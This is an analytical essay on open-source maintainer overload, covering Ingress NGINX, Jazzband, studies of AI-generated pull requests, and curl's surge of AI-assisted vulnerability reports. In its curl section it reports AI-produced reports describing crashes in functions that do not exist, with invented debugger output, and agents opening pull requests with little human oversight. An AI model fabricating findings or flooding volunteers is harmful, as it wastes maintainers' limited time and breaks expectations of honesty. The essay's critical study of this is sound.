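Other projects decide to stop. Ingress NGINX directed traffic from the internet to programs running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), only one or two people had developed it for years, working evenings and weekends. In 2024 they announced plans to wind it down and build a replacement. Even the announcement attracted hardly any help, and the replacement never matured. Kubernetes' organisers then decided to end all releases, including security fixes, in March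 2026.

Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), a statement from two of the project's committees, cites internal research by the monitoring company Datadog that about half of cloud native environments (systems designed to run on rented computers in data centres) relied on the software. Existing installations would keep working after March but receive no more repairs, so a user who paid no attention might notice that repairs had stopped only after an attack.

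The committees also wrote that new resources could no longer save the project. Years earlier, its developers had let users insert their own configuration text almost anywhere, which was convenient but later proved to be a serious security weakness. With enough people, they might have gradually replaced such features, but by 2026 the committees considered the remaining design impossible to maintain. The shortage of people was therefore worse than a backlog, which a project can still clear if help arrives late.

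Ingress NGINX's maintainers kept asking for contributors and didn't get them, so the project isn't a very good example of a maintainer overwhelmed by pull requests. It lacked people who would take lasting responsibility for difficult code, and more one-time contributors wouldn't have met that need.

Jannis Leidel founded Jazzband more than ten years ago to make maintaining Python projects less lonely. Every member could change the projects' code, sort issues and merge pull requests. Over the decade, it grew to 3,135 members and looked after 84 projects, with 81 project leads. Judging by these numbers, it should have been unusually safe.

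But every project transfer, lead appointment and change to publishing permissions went through Leidel. Volunteers offered to share this work and then stepped back, which he blames on his own failure to organise it. In a 2021 talk he presented a plan for a larger management team and more funding, but little of it happened. Leidel calls himself "a single point of failure for 71 projects". A truck factor based on files couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't measure who can grant access, which only he could do.

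In March 2026 Leidel closed Jazzband to new members and began winding it down. The immediate reason was a flood of AI-generated spam, which made it unsafe to give every newcomer the right to change code, but he writes that problems had been visible for much longer. He offers to transfer each repository and to help with publishing rights. Several projects have moved to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators that takes projects built around the web framework Django. Leidel knows of no equivalent for Jazzband's non-Django projects, which include pip-tools, a package with 23 million downloads a month.

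### Does each departure cause the next?

Part of Heath's "death spiral" is hard to dispute because it is arithmetic. When a maintainer leaves, the same work falls to fewer people. If a project receives 14 submissions a week and has four maintainers who can each review five, the load ρ is 0.7, and in the same simple queueing model as before, an average submission gets a decision in just over a day. If one maintainer leaves, the load rises to 0.93 and the average wait to a week. If another leaves, the load rises to 1.4 and the queue grows by four submissions every week.

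The smaller the team, the more work each departure adds for those who remain. When one of four maintainers leaves, each of the others has a third more to do. When one of two leaves, the other has twice as much to do and must also learn unfamiliar code. If the extra work wears that person out, they may leave too.

Other factors work in the opposite direction. A regular contributor may step up once the need is obvious. Avelino and colleagues found that 77% of the rescuers they surveyed at least partly recognised that their project was at risk. People may also stop sending pull requests to a project that doesn't answer, which reduces the review load.

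Long-term data on this are scarce. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, is the sort of case the theory predicts. Avelino and colleagues identified six developers who knew most of its code. Five made their last commits before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015, after which contributions fell sharply. Perhaps the last one gave up because the others had gone. But a non-profit that supported the library also seems to have become inactive in 2014, and the commit history doesn't record how many hours anyone worked.

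The five projects that Foucault and colleagues followed over several years show no spiral. People constantly came and went, while the number who stayed remained fairly stable after early growth. But these were large, successful projects, and a project in a spiral would have been unlikely to be selected.

Miller and colleagues came closest to testing whether heavy support work drives people out. Contributors who did more than the average share of support work had 1.43 times the risk of leaving, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Based on the published error, the plausible range is about 0.8 to 2.4, so support work might make no difference or might double the risk. More active contributors were much less likely to leave. That doesn't fit a simple theory of overload, but people who are losing interest probably do less before they stop.

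Two thirds of the losses in the 2019 study by Avelino and colleagues happened in projects with a truck factor of one, meaning that they depended on a single core developer. No other core developer was left to take on extra work, so most of these cases can't be explained by a cycle in which one departure overloads the remaining maintainers and leads them to leave too. Such a cycle may matter mainly in teams of two to five, which are too small to absorb a departure easily. To test this, researchers would have to record each maintainer's review work before and after a colleague leaves, and then see who leaves next. No study appears to have done this.

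A departure can also add work for other projects. Kubernetes told Ingress NGINX users to move to one of several alternatives. None is a direct replacement, so the maintainers of those alternatives can expect many questions from people migrating in a hurry. Django Commons had five administrators for 15 projects when Leidel recommended it to everyone moving a Django project out of Jazzband.

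## How AI changed the flow of pull requests

Jazzband could give every newcomer access to its code for ten years partly because few people bothered to send bad changes. Writing a plausible one took effort, and Raymond had relied on that effort to filter out bad changes. Generative AI removed most of the work of writing a plausible change, but reviewing one still takes nearly as much work as before.

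Suppose a student is willing to work five hours to get one merged change on her GitHub profile. If writing the change takes four hours, she should try only where she has at least an 80% chance of acceptance, so she picks a project she knows and reads its rules. If an AI tool writes the change in six minutes, a 2% chance is enough. In five hours she can send fifty pull requests and expect one merge, while reviewers who take half an hour on each will need 25 hours. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that writing code faster affects which changes people send as well as how many.

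The same tool also helps careful contributors, who can now send two good changes in the time one used to take. Whether a project gains or loses depends on which kind of contributor increases their output more, which is hard to guess without data.

Reviewers also lost some of the clues they had relied on. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, by Afroz, Miller and colleagues, analyses 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 threads from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers. One mentor used to be able to tell from a patch what had confused its author, but wrote that "now these gaps are smeared by LLM" (a large language model). Others described fake screenshots of screens that didn't exist, and someone who filed a nonsensical issue and then sent a pull request that deleted large blocks of code to "fix" it.

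Some of these people blamed the job market, because applicants want a busy GitHub profile to show employers. One suspected that attackers were building realistic profiles, much as Jia Tan had earned trust at xz before adding the backdoor. These blog posts and Reddit threads help explain the problem but can't show how common it is, because the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "AI-generated pull requests".

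### Pull requests in 2025

Afroz and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 294 GitHub repositories. They chose popular, continuously active ones from a directory of projects that label easy tasks for beginners. After they removed accounts marked as bots, the data covered 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from January 2023 to December 2025.

AI tools reached all of these projects at about the same time, so the researchers had no natural comparison group and compared 2025 with a forecast instead. They fitted a Bayesian structural time series model to the usual level and weekly variation of each measure in 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict 2025 as if nothing had changed. The table shows the difference between the actual and forecast figures as a percentage of the forecast.

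| | Everyone | Returning contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 6.8% increase comes to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project. At half an hour each, they would add less than an hour of review per project each week. Most teams could handle this, but it would raise the load ρ of a project near its review capacity from 0.95 to 1.01, just past its limit.

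Returning contributors sent about 497 of the extra 520 pull requests. Judging by the published effects, one-time contributors sent only about one in eighteen of all pull requests, so these data don't fit very well with the popular view that strangers are flooding projects with pull requests. However, the definition misses some strangers, because someone who sends three careless pull requests to the same project counts as a returning contributor. It also counts someone who sends one pull request to each of fifty projects as a one-time contributor in all fifty.

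The merge rate of one-time contributors changed far more than their numbers did. It fell by 18.18% in relative terms, so maintainers merged roughly 40% of these contributors' pull requests instead of the expected 50%.

Multiplying volume by merge rate gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests were merged. Overall, projects merged about 5.7% more than forecast, so as a group they weren't under an attention constraint in 2025. But one-time contributors sent more pull requests and had about 13% fewer merged. Their submissions may have gotten worse, or maintainers may have had less time and patience for strangers. The merge rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to a project worried about finding its next maintainer.

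The merge rates in the table aren't quite consistent. Every pull request came from either a returning or a one-time contributor, and the mix of the two hardly changed, so the overall fall should lie between 3.45% and 18.18%, but the published figure is 1.06%. The researchers forecast each series separately, so the results needn't agree, but the mismatch suggests that an overall change of 1% or 2% is within the method's error. If the true fall was nearer 4%, merged pull requests were only about 2.5% above forecast.

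Part of the increase was probably ordinary work by employees. The researchers' example is Kibana, a data-charting tool developed by the company Elastic. It received 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The 2025 increase of 181 a week equals about a third of the excess the model found across all 294 projects. Elastic's engineers probably write most of Kibana's pull requests, and if AI helped them work faster, the extra ones weren't necessarily slop.

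### How much the forecast can show

The model's estimate of AI's effect includes everything unusual about 2025. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that other changes that year, such as GitHub's growth, could have produced some of the gap between the forecast and the actual figures. They couldn't see who used AI. The 1 January 2025 cutoff is a convenience, since no particular event happened on that date. Many developers already used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot in 2023 and 2024, so the forecast includes some AI-assisted work and the gap may understate AI's total effect.

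The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that the break had come in January 2024. A sound method should find little or no effect at this false date. The test found no significant effect on pull requests but did find effects on issues, so issues were already departing from their earlier pattern before 2025.

The researchers had predicted more issues, but the number fell by 8.12% before rising sharply near the end of the year. They suggest that coding assistants affected pull requests first, and that tools that scan code and write bug reports arrived later. People may also have begun to ask a chatbot for help instead of filing an issue. Either explanation could be true, but because the placebo test failed, the issue figures are poor evidence for both.

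The share of issues completed fell most steeply at the end of 2025. This may be partly because issues opened then had less time to be completed before the researchers collected their data. The same could apply to pull requests if the merge rate counts those still open as unmerged.

The placebo test covered only the measures for all contributors together, so it did not include the 18.18% fall for one-time contributors. That fall is still the study's most convincing result because it was 2.84 standard deviations of the series before 2025, compared with only 0.69 for the increase in pull requests.

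The sample is biased towards finding an effect, because projects that advertise beginner tasks attract newcomers. It also leaves out small projects with little traffic, which are the most common kind. The data stop at the end of 2025, just before the number of pull requests that maintainers called slop began to rise steeply.

### What maintainers called slop in 2026

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories, covering the period up to the end of July 2026, and found 1,786 pull requests flagged as slop after removing 173 false matches. Maintainers often flagged a pull request by renaming it.

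Maintainers flagged 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025, 62 of those opened in January 2026 and 342 of those opened in May. The count stayed near that level in June (327) and July (335). More than half of all flagged pull requests came from these three months, so the study by Afroz and colleagues does not cover most of the increase. The timing fits the spread of agents, AI programs that can find a task, write the code and its description, and open the pull request with little human help. But the phrase "AI slop" also became popular in these years, and some maintainers may have started to label pull requests that they would previously have closed without a label.

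The count is a lower bound because it excludes slop that maintainers closed without labelling, and Raskin and colleagues can't estimate how much of that there was. It also excludes deleted pull requests. Seven disappeared between the automated search and the manual reading, so others had probably disappeared before the search began.

The forecast implied about 27,000 extra pull requests in 294 projects during 2025. The other study found that maintainers of 10,000 projects flagged fewer than 150 pull requests as slop that year. Either maintainers labelled hardly any of the slop they received, or most of the extra pull requests weren't slop, and both are probably true to some extent.

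Maintainers can also make the opposite error and mistake a beginner's clumsy code for AI output. For 117 pull requests, the only reason they gave for their decision was that the work looked AI-generated. Only 4.1% of authors objected to the decision, which suggests that wrongful accusations were fairly rare, though a discouraged newcomer might leave without objecting.

### Why a few projects get so much of it

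Two repositories accounted for 42% of the flagged pull requests. Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291. Only 74 other repositories had any.

The flagged pull requests came from many people rather than a handful of spammers. Transformers received them from 298 people and Click from 256. Across the dataset, the typical author had one flagged pull request, although one person had 52. Raskin and colleagues suggest that a project's popularity and the way it labels issues affect how exposed it is to these pull requests. Lists of beginner tasks, which used to attract future contributors, also make it easy for agents to find issues to target.

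Labelling habits probably exaggerate the concentration. A project that labels every bad pull request will appear far worse affected than one that has the same problem but no label. Even so, labels alone are unlikely to explain a difference between 454 and zero. By mid-2026, a few projects were regularly dealing with slop.

The typical flagged pull request consisted of a single commit that changed two files and added 33 lines. Gousios and colleagues' study of 166,884 pull requests, published before AI coding tools, found the same medians for commits and files. Maintainers had merged about 85% of the pull requests in that study, compared with 0.6% of the flagged ones. Size therefore doesn't help maintainers recognise typical slop. A link to an issue doesn't help much either, since two thirds of the flagged pull requests had one. Only 13.9% of authors disclosed at the outset that they had used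 AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

Automated tests caught few of these pull requests. Maintainers cited a failed build in 42 cases, but they said the changes made no sense in 122, were pointless in 92 and duplicated another pull request in 76. Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers closed or flagged most of the pull requests without giving a reason, but their own count is 439, or about a quarter.

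The typical rejected pull request had one comment and was closed within about six hours. Most of that time was spent waiting, and with so little discussion, maintainers probably spent only a few minutes on many of these requests. If so, other submissions reduced projects' output more. Maintainers may well reject the more convincing ones as ordinary bad code, without calling them "slop".

### What maintainers estimate

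Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions. For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers on those projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their reviews. Maintainers of these larger projects worried most about burnout, while maintainers of small projects still worried most about code quality.

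According to ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」*, a Japanese news report on the survey, 59% of maintainers said that contributions had increased since generative AI took off, as did 69% of those on large projects. Having more reviewers to share the work doesn't seem to have protected the large projects.

The survey had 234 respondents, including contributors who aren't maintainers. Neither Carter nor Help Net Security reports how many were maintainers. If half of the respondents were maintainers and half of those worked on large projects, the 64% would come from fewer than 60 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

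The sample probably wasn't random either. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, apparently the questionnaire behind the report, was open to any open-source contributor or maintainer. It took 15 to 20 minutes, and respondents were offered a discount on the foundation's training courses and exams. People with strong feelings about AI, possibly both enthusiasts and exhausted maintainers, were presumably more willing to take part.

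It is also unclear what the 25% measures. Carter describes submissions that are low-quality *and* AI-generated, but Help Net Security writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good work done with AI and bad work done without it. Either way, the figure is an impression, and a maintainer will probably remember a few bad pull requests better than the larger number of sensible ones she merged the same week.

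If slop had made up a quarter of pull requests in 2025 and maintainers had rejected nearly all of it, the merge rate should have fallen much further than Afroz and colleagues found. The estimates could still be right for late 2026, after agents had spread. The 25% figure is best treated as a sign that many maintainers feel swamped, not as an input to the load model.

Contributors gave a rather different account. In Carter's summary, 61% said they checked AI-assisted code line by line and tested it thoroughly before submitting it, and only 5% admitted to little or no checking. Both accounts could be true if careless contributors send far more pull requests than others. If 5% of contributors were careless and each sent six times as many pull requests as each of the others, they would produce 24% of the total. But the typical author in the data from Raskin and colleagues had only one flagged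 pull request, which counts against this explanation. It is more likely that people who submit code they haven't read don't fill in surveys about open source, or don't admit it when they do.

### Gains in participation and output

In the same survey, 71% of maintainers said that AI lowers the barrier to contributing. The same share of contributors said they were more willing to work on a project in an unfamiliar language or codebase, including 43% who were much more willing. Two thirds of respondents said they used the time AI saved them to deal with technical debt (old shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder), which tired maintainers often put off.

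AI may also shorten reviews. According to Carter, 77% of maintainers use AI tools to summarise complicated code or look for faults, and maintainers estimated that AI cut the time they spent evaluating proposals by 26%. This is compatible with longer reviews on large projects, because each reading can take less time while a pull request needs more rounds before it is fit to merge. The savings are self-reported and shrink for difficult work, with 21% of developers saying AI made them slower on the most complex tasks.

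More maintainers thought that AI increased the need for mentoring (46%) than thought it reduced it (22% according to Carter, 32% according to ITmedia). Mentoring new contributors takes time, so a project can lose review hours as it gains participants, at least until some of the newcomers become reviewers.

Research on GitHub Copilot, which began as a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, points to a similar trade-off. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of Copilot by Song, Agarwal and Wen, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, as evidence that AI assistance lets new contributors take part but can also slow the coordination of shared work. Frank Nagle writes on the PyTorch website that he and his colleagues found that developers with Copilot spent more time writing code. Wang and colleagues had found that maintainers of large projects were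 instead moving away from writing code and towards discussion and upkeep.

The data in the study by Song and colleagues predate today's agents, which limits how well its findings apply now. Someone using the early Copilot still had to choose a task, open the code and decide what to accept, so part of the old filter remained. An agent can do all of that itself. Agents may have increased the benefits for committed contributors, but they also let uncommitted ones send more pull requests.

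There is also some evidence that AI hasn't made accepted code less stable. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 151 repositories whose developers said they used generative AI. It found no general increase in code churn, the amount of code that developers change or rewrite, although critics had expected one. By contrast, Afroz and colleagues cite a CodeRabbit report that AI-generated pull requests contain 1.7 times as many problems as human ones, though CodeRabbit sells AI code review and benefits from that finding. Both results can be true if reviewers catch most of the extra problems before merging. Maintainers would then be doing more work to keep the code stable, and measures of churn wouldn't show that work.

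## When reports get better and the load still rises: the curl project

Vulnerability reports to curl improved in the spring of 2026, but the maintainers had more work than before. If slop were the main cause of overload, better AI tools would relieve maintainers by improving the submissions.

curl is a command-line tool and library that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Seven experienced maintainers form its security team. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it. He writes often about the reports they receive, so curl's record is unusually detailed. Most of it is one man's account, although curl has also published many of the reports, which lets outsiders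 check his verdicts.

If bad reports are overloading the team, the load should fall when the confirmed rate rises. If the team simply has more reports to judge than it has time for, the load should depend on the number of reports and the hours each one takes, as in the formula for ρ, regardless of how good the reports are.

### False reports in 2025

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, the project received 477 reports in the first five and a half years, of which 73 (15%) described a vulnerability, 92 (19%) an ordinary bug and 311 (65%) neither. The last group did little harm, since the team could dismiss most of them in a few minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, convincing reports that were wrong, because they could take a long time to disprove.

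AI made such reports common. By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) examines one of these AI slop reports. It described a crash that never happened, in a function that didn't exist, and included invented output from a debugging tool.

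Each report took three or four members of the team half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Eight reports arrived in one week that summer. Shared evenly, that is about four reports per member, or at least two hours' work, which would take up most of the time of a member who has three hours a week.

Reports then came in faster. By September 2025 the team was getting three or four a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). His weekly email *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* counts nine in a week, one of them real, and mentions a report 736 lines long. In January 2026, ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that seven had arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the total since New Year to twenty. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

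### Ending the bounty

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He wanted to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. At the same time, he moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that fewer reports arrived over the next two weeks, though some were still slop. GitHub's system lacked things the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, and Stenberg announced on his blog that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

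Because the bounty and the platform changed at the same time, nobody can say which change caused the drop. The drop didn't last. Reports soon came faster than ever from people who could expect no payment, so the bounty can't explain the volume in 2026. It may not fully explain the volume in 2025 either. HackerOne told curl that other open-source programmes with paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase while curl's reports rose sharply.

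### Better reports, and more of them

In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post on daniel.haxx.se from 22 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The confirmed rate had returned to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, gave an average of one every 20 hours. The other intervals in this table follow from the report counts he gave.

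| Period | Reports | Average interval | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 6 or 7 a month | 4 to 5 days | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | 84 hours | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 or 4 a week | 42 to 56 hours | under 5% (whole year) |
| April 2026 | about 8 a week | 20 hours | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | 2.4 hours | – |

Although a higher share of reports were confirmed in April 2026, the team rejected about twice as many a week as in the year of slop. That year it received 3.5 reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, so about 3.3 a week were not vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the number was about 7. On these averages, the team also had at least seven times as many real vulnerabilities to deal with.

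Many of the rejected reports still led to work. Over much of 2026, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug, compared with 19% up to 2024. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60% of reports described something the team ought to fix.

Stenberg thinks better tools explain the change. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, a Swedish news report, he said that HackerOne had done basically nothing new and that projects that don't use it had seen the same improvement. By October he was saying that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

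Bad reports seem to have caused much of the strain in 2025, when the team received less than half as many reports as in 2026. But most of the bad reports had gone by 2026, so they can't be the reason the load was higher that year.

### What a good report costs

Somebody on the team usually answers a new report within an hour. Several members then check whether the claim is true, which can mean reading a network protocol's specification, studying the code and running the reporter's demonstration. If the behaviour is real, they must decide whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or something the documentation already warns about. Stenberg finds AI tools good at spotting bugs but weak at making this distinction.

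The team also has to check for duplicates. Many people run the same tools on the same code, so the team may receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Until late October 2026, every report stayed private while the team worked on it, so someone who found a flaw could not tell whether it had already been reported.

A confirmed vulnerability needs much more work. The team has to prepare the fix, the release and the public warning, and agree on a severity with the reporter, who usually thinks the flaw is worse than the team does. Someone also works out when the flaw entered the code, so that users know which versions it affects, and registers the flaw as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

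The team can dismiss an obviously false report in a few minutes, but a true one has to go through every step. According to Stenberg's October slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. A tool that writes patches would therefore save only a small part of the time, because most of it is spent assessing reports.

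A working demonstration of a flaw used to be hard to produce, and reporters can now get one from AI with a prompt or two. But reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and few reporters help fix the flaws.

The slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a company application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent half an hour on each one, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes. The half hour is an assumption, and the firm has an interest in making plain AI scans look expensive, but even at three minutes per finding the review would cost 40 times as much.

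In *The pressure*, a post on daniel.haxx.se written before the June release, Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one new report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He spent almost all his days on them. His wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. He admitted that the team could ignore every report, but their sense of responsibility stopped them, much as it did the maintainers Heath interviewed about burnout.

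### A month without reports

By 12 June, eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. A week earlier the number had been thirteen, which was already a record. The team then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a pause it called the "summer of bliss". Ordinary issues and pull requests stayed open, and paying customers kept their support.

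The break was a rough test of what had been wearing the team out, since only the reports stopped. In a post written as it ended, Stenberg says the maintainers felt relief within days. They reviewed waiting pull requests, returned to neglected parts of the code and improved the documentation, as one would expect if vulnerability reports had been taking time away from other work. But some of the relief surely came from summer holidays, and the queues of issues and pull requests grew for a while because people were away.

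The month passed without a known emergency, but Stenberg wrote about it too early to know whether attackers had benefited. He also noticed that no company bought a new support contract for cover during the break.

The reports resumed in August. The team had to stop assessing them for a few days to get a 2 September release right, then returned to what Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* called an extensive queue. Most of it came from Aisle, a company that finds vulnerabilities with AI. A single skilled reporter with a good tool can apparently fill a seven-person team's queue, whereas the slop flagged in pull requests came from hundreds of people.

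### The flaws that AI found

This work benefited users. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning open-source code. When a program uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the attacker's code on the user's machine. An attack would need an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and a crash was the most likely result, according to daniel.haxx.se. The team still rated the flaw high, the second most serious of curl's four levels and a rating it had given only twice since 2021.

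The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, compared with nine in the September release. In 2024, curl was finding about twelve a year. AI scans that the project ran or accepted also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. All these faults were already in the code, and attackers can run the same tools.

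But the benefit varies widely from report to report. Almost every vulnerability found in curl in recent years has been low or medium severity. Stenberg complains that many of the latest can be triggered only by a combination of options nobody would use. He argues that publishing these protects no one and makes work for the project and everyone who has to respond.

Curl's experience with Anthropic's tools shows how hard it is to know in advance which reports will matter. In May, someone scanned curl for Stenberg with Anthropic's Mythos model. The company had called the model too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the security team agreed with one, at low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Four months later, another Anthropic tool found one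 of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which the team would have missed if it had stopped reading the company's reports in May.

### Ten reports a day

In mid-October Stenberg set aside a Saturday to catch up on reports. Over that weekend and the following days, about ten new ones arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If three or four people had spent half an hour on each, as in 2025, a week of reports at that rate would have taken about 120 hours, or 17 hours for each member of the team. The better reports take longer than half an hour, so the total would be higher unless fewer people looked at each one.

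In response, the team asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues from 26 October, and kept only high and critical ones private. The change affects most reports, since the team had quickly rated more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that handling minor vulnerabilities publicly doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. He also hopes they will catch incomplete fixes before a release, because researchers now feed every published fix to AI models to see what it missed. The drawback is that attackers learn of minor flaws somewhat earlier. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, thinks secrecy now protects little, since anyone with a widely available tool can find the same flaw the next day.

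The second rule allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. In January, Stenberg had written that pull requests were not a problem for curl because about 200 automated checks filtered out bad ones before a person looked. In his slides of 6 October, he still said that the flood hadn't reached pull requests. By 24 October, he described a steep rise in pull requests made with AI over the previous month or so, some from people who didn't seem to understand their own changes. Projects such as Transformers had this problem months earlier.

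In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) disagrees with the many people who told him to ignore the slop. He says the reports are usually correct, so they aren't slop, and that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves users exposed no matter who or what found it. curl has no legal duty to fix anything, but its reputation depends on fixing vulnerabilities, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

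The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because the CVE system allows appeals. If curl refused to register a real vulnerability, somebody else would, and the team would have to deal with the flaw anyway. The team therefore has less control over its workload than outsiders might think. It can still decline reports that describe no realistic harm, and Stenberg intends to do that more often.

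### Forty-five findings at once

In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. On 5 November an automated email arrived listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 as separate public issues over several days to soften the effect on the team. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on the claims.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
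|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the matter backwards. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The confirmed rate of 11% was below the 2026 average, but curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The tool was better at finding problems in the code than at judging their risk. Something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. A year earlier, the team had worked through 809 possible issues from Aisle and another tool, ZeroPath, and about 15% were real problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The tools and thresholds were different, but the improvement is large. Yet 40 of the 45 findings weren't the vulnerabilities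 the tool had reported, and people who know curl well still had to work that out.

The team worked hard for days to reach the 45 verdicts. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and nobody had yet analysed the other 23 findings. Stenberg had joined willingly, partly because he expected other people to find and report the same flaws if Anthropic didn't. He wrote that curl might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial.

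### How general the case is

In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, writes that more than twenty confirmed it, and his later list includes Firefox, Django, git, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who hadn't seen the trend had little reason to answer. Most of the listed projects are well known, and many handle network traffic or encryption, which attracts security researchers. The poll therefore provides almost no evidence about small packages that do neither.

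Ruby is on the list too, although its paid programme had seen no meaningful rise in reports in 2025, when curl was receiving so much slop. Node.js had seen no such rise either, and its maintainers agreed with Stenberg in a discussion on LinkedIn. Apparently the good reports of 2026 also went to projects that had largely avoided the bad ones a year earlier, which suggests that curl was unusual in 2025 but much less so in 2026.

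In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. He said some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report may take a maintainer two to eight hours. By those figures, a popular project's reports used to take 4 to 24 hours a week. A batch of 100 would take 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

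Robinson was giving an estimate, not survey results, and Axios doesn't say how many projects have received such a batch. The maintainers in the article also complained that the reports they received lacked detail and that the people who sent them often couldn't answer questions about the flaw. The article appeared after curl had reopened its HackerOne page, so some projects still had curl's 2025 problem when curl was already getting good reports.

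Most projects would cope less well than curl with the same number of reports. curl has seven people to assess them, some of whom can work on the project full time, while about half of the maintainers in Tidelift's last survey worked alone. curl has also spent decades removing the flaws that are easy to find. Stenberg expects projects that have never scanned their code with AI to find a huge number of flaws, so a larger share of the reports they receive may be valid and need full handling.

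## Ways to relieve the load and what they cost

A project with more to review than its maintainers have time for can lower ρ = λs / H by cutting the number of submissions (λ), spending less time on each one (s), or finding more hours (H). curl tried to cut submissions by ending its bounty, and hopes to find more hours by handling minor vulnerabilities in public. Cutting submissions is usually the easiest option, since changing a setting or adding a line to the contribution rules takes minutes and needs no money or new colleagues.

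### GitHub's new settings

In February, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn pull requests off or reserve them for collaborators, the people with permission to change the code. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open-source programmes, explained why in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. The title refers to Usenet, an early discussion network where new university students arrived every September and the regulars taught them the customs, until home internet access brought in newcomers all year round. Wolf thinks open source has lost a similar barrier, the effort that Raymond relied on, although that effort also kept good people out.

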